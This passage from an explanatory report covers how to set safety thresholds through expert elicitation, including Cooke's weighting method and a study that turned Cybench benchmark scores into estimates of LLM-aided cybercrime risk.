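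The earlier example of a train in fog shows how this works. With a limit of 1% overall and a miss rate of 0.8% outside fog,

highest miss rate in fog = 0.8% + 0.2% / share of encounters in fog

Drivers, signallers and meteorologists can estimate the unknown share. Suppose their best estimate is 5%, which gives the earlier limit of 4.8%, and they are 95% sure that the share is no more than 10%. Using the more cautious 10% lowers the limit to 2.8%.

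A cautious figure is the better choice for a threshold. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rough estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to work on first. A panel too uncertain to set a limit may still be able to rank the concerns.

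### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Some experts give better estimates than others. Roger Cooke, who developed the best-known method for weighting experts, writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. His method instead tests experts with "seed questions" from their own field, where the analyst knows the answers but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

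Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The three values divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If p is the expected share for a range, s the actual share and N the number of questions, the mismatch is

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score rewards narrow ranges:

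I = Σ p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the whole scale that each range covers, and the analyst averages I over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off.

In this invented example, two experts answer 20 questions on scales from 0 to 100. Expert A always places the three values at 20, 50 and 80, and expert B always places them at 40, 50 and 60.

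| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Information score | | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Weight, without a cut-off | | 97% | 3% |

B's ranges are narrower, but the true value falls outside them eight times instead of the expected two, so B gets almost no weight. If A's estimate of the share of encounters in fog averages 8% and B's averages 2%, the weighted estimate is 7.8% and the unweighted one is 5%. The resulting fog limit is 3.4% with weights and 4.8% without.

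The weights can depend on very few answers. If the true value had fallen outside B's ranges six times instead of eight, three times above and three times below, B's weight would be 35% and the fog limit would be 4.2%.

### How well weighted and unweighted panels perform

Experts are worth testing, since Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that panels weighted by the experts' performance beat equally weighted panels in 32 of those studies.

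This comparison favours the weights because it uses the same seed questions to set them and to judge the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of an older set of 45 studies, in which weighting won 44 times, and adds that the results were scored with Cooke's own formula. Tests on new questions are rarely possible because most studies concern things that nobody can observe soon.

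Researchers can instead split the seed questions, set the weights on one part and test them on the other. *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* describes work by Eggstaff and others that did this for every possible split in 62 studies. The commentary, written by users of Cooke's method, presents the results as support for the weights. But Williams and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite some evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse.

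Asking experts for ranges and using them seems to improve a team's combined estimate more than weighting the experts by performance. The evidence comes from the largest data set, covering 530 experts and 580 seed questions, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the middle of the result was 46% better than combining only their middle values with equal weights. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%, so more than two thirds of the gain came from the ranges.

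Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning extreme errors are fairly common. If so, averaging more forecasts may not bring the result closer to the truth.

Calleo found a further problem in October 2026. The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several places or years. One unusual winter can make a good expert wrong on many questions at once. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If B's 20 questions counted as 12 independent ones, a simple correction would raise B's weight from 3% to 23%.

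A team setting a threshold should therefore collect ranges from experts, calculate the result with and without weights, and use the weights only if it has enough varied seed questions. If the two results lead to very different limits, the limit depends on which experts the team believes, and the more cautious value is safer.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

The train team has to convert a component's score into a chance of harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to make a similar conversion for large language models (LLMs) in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, and published every answer. The harm in their pilot study comes from criminals who misuse a model rather than from a vehicle, but in both cases the link between score and harm is missing.

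The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Each exercise's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The risk was that a crime group that had already tricked its way into a large company would develop and deploy malware there. The experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from an LLM that could reliably solve a particular exercise but nothing harder. Professional forecasters had put the chance without an LLM at 25%.

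Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI, and 11 accepted. Two could not attend, and two left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered everything, but two had misunderstood the question, so the researchers excluded their answers, leaving seven people for the first two exercises and five for the other three.

The two-hour workshop took place online. The experts worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation separated. For each exercise they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The table shows the revised estimates, with averages calculated from the published answers.

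| Hardest exercise the LLM can solve | Fastest human team | Group A, average | Group B, average | Lowest and highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 25.5% to 30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 41.5% | 28% | 27% to 45% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 30% to 45% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 33% to 60% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 38% to 75% |

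The groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that the benchmark's exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. It also argued that few criminals know how to use an LLM well.

Averaging hides this disagreement. The average for the hardest exercise is 58%, but nobody gave an answer within 11 points of it. If a regulator wanted to keep the chance of success below 35%, a model that solves the 42-minute exercise would be too dangerous by Group A's estimates, while even one that solves the 244-minute exercise would be acceptable by Group B's.

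The discussion cleared up some misunderstandings. One expert changed their answer for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30%. But it also moved people's answers closer to those of their own group. For the fourth exercise, the gap between the group averages grew from 18 points before the discussion to 25 after.

Murray and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. They consider the method promising but acknowledge that the panel was small, the time was short, and the estimates were biased upward because the exercises always became harder. The scenario did not specify how well the company defends itself or how long the criminals have, and the experts asked about both. Murray and colleagues recommend more detailed scenarios and tests that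 are closer to the real harm, since more exercises of the same kind would not settle the disagreement.

### Follow-up studies in 2025 and 2026

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine kinds of attack. Human experts worked on one of them, ransomware against smaller companies. Nine of the 43 people invited took part, and each had to make 50 estimates, in two rounds with a workshop in between.

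More time did not remove the basic difficulties. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's value for the case with AI help was a third of their value for the case without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should normally give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

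Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot with panels of LLMs that played five security specialists. Answers from one of the models, GPT-5.1, differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The true probability is unknown, so the model's agreement with Group A does not show that Group A was right.

The LLM panels may be more useful for testing the questions. In a repeat of the ransomware study, they gave surprisingly low values for the damage per attack. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the average payment in the briefing, $550,000, by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question asked only about the payment. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human estimates. A train team could check its questions for ambiguity in the same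 way before asking its experts.

Lorenz and Fritz also found that discussion narrows the spread of answers more than it reduces the real uncertainty. They recommend judging a panel's uncertainty by the spread of its first-round answers.

Jackson and colleagues think expert elicitation is increasingly used partly to compensate for tests that fail to measure what matters, and they want both the tests and the elicitation to improve. For a train or car, this means using a simulator to measure whatever it can, such as which errors cause collisions, and asking experts only about the rest.

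### Objections and replies

Scores from the 33 studies show that experts are often overconfident. The usual remedy is to ask for ranges, test the experts on seed questions and combine several people's answers. This helps, but the range from a panel that has never answered seed questions may be far too narrow. Replacing people with LLMs does not solve the problem. When Lorenz and Fritz tested LLM panels on known benchmark results, the panels' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

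A second worry is that experts treat whatever the detector has achieved as good enough, as may have happened with SMIRK's 93% and the lane-keeping accuracy of 0.889. A team can guard against this by collecting the experts' estimates before any of them see the detector's results. But Schnitzer and colleagues want thresholds to reflect the state of the art as well as the application, so achieved performance would still influence the threshold. If the best available detector cannot meet a risk-based limit, the team should add safeguards or restrict where the train may run.

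Commercial pressure is harder to remove. The manufacturer's engineers know that a strict limit could delay the product. Private answers make it easier for them to give an unwelcome number, and separating colleagues, as the pilot did, keeps managers from influencing subordinates in the discussion. Outside experts and an independent assessor also help. But the manufacturer usually pays the facilitator, chooses the panel and supplies much of the evidence. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that developers report their successes and leave out failures. An assessor should therefore ask who selected the experts and what material they received.

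The most serious objection to relying on experts is that accidents are too rare to show whether their judgements are any good. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. Seed questions can instead come from events that are common enough to measure. The Brexit study used past changes in food prices, and a train team could use measured braking distances, reports of trespassers or results from test runs that the experts haven't seen. The questions should cover different lines and seasons to reduce the correlation between them. Calleo calculates that if the correlation between any two questions is at least 0.25, a set of any size is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

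This is only a partial answer, because someone who estimates braking distances well may still be wrong about how often people walk on the track in fog. A threshold based on such estimates should therefore be provisional, and the team needs to write down what would change it.

### What to record with a threshold

A record for each threshold would make the justification in the safety case specific. The example below uses the invented fog limit.

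| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | The detection function misses at most 2.8% of people in fog, counted per encounter. The test consists of 106 independent encounters without a miss. |
| Reason | The function may fail in 1% of all encounters and misses 0.8% outside fog. The panel is 95% sure that no more than 10% of dangerous encounters happen in fog. |
| Dissent | One signaller thinks the share could be 20%, because people cross more often when nobody can see them. The limit would then be 1.8%. |
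| Assumptions | Fog means visibility below 200 metres. The train runs at up to 120 km/h. The 0.8% comes from tests on the same line. |
| Reopen if | More than 10% of the encounters logged in a year happen in fog, the miss rate outside fog exceeds 0.8%, or the train moves to another line. |

The reason should show which parts are calculation, comparison, measurement or judgement. Here the 1% comes from a comparison with drivers, the 0.8% from tests, the 10% from judgement and the 2.8% from a calculation that combines them. The record should also give the date, name the people involved and state whether they had already seen the detector's results.

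Disagreement among the experts needs to be recorded separately because a combined number hides it. Murray and colleagues anonymously published each expert's first and second answers with the reasons, so Lorenz and Fritz could later calculate how far apart the two groups were. If Murray and colleagues had published only the pilot's average of 58%, nobody outside could have known that the panel was split.

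The event that triggers a review of a threshold has to be specific enough for someone to notice. In early 2025, models could reliably solve only the easier exercises in Cybench, and a model that could solve nearly all of them was hypothetical. According to *CT0* (2026), the best systems have since solved more than 80% of a selection of 33 exercises, with up to three attempts at each. A company that had based a limit on the pilot's estimate for early-2025 models would now need to reconsider it. If the company had agreed in advance to review the limit once a model solved, for example, more than half of the benchmark, it would have known when to do so.

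On a railway, the warning may come too slowly. A fleet of 30 trains meets at most about 30 dangerous obstacles a year, so four encounters in fog would exceed 10%, and that could happen by chance. The operator could instead log every person the trains detect near the track. This would give far more data, but it would include people who were never in danger and leave out those the detector missed in the fog.
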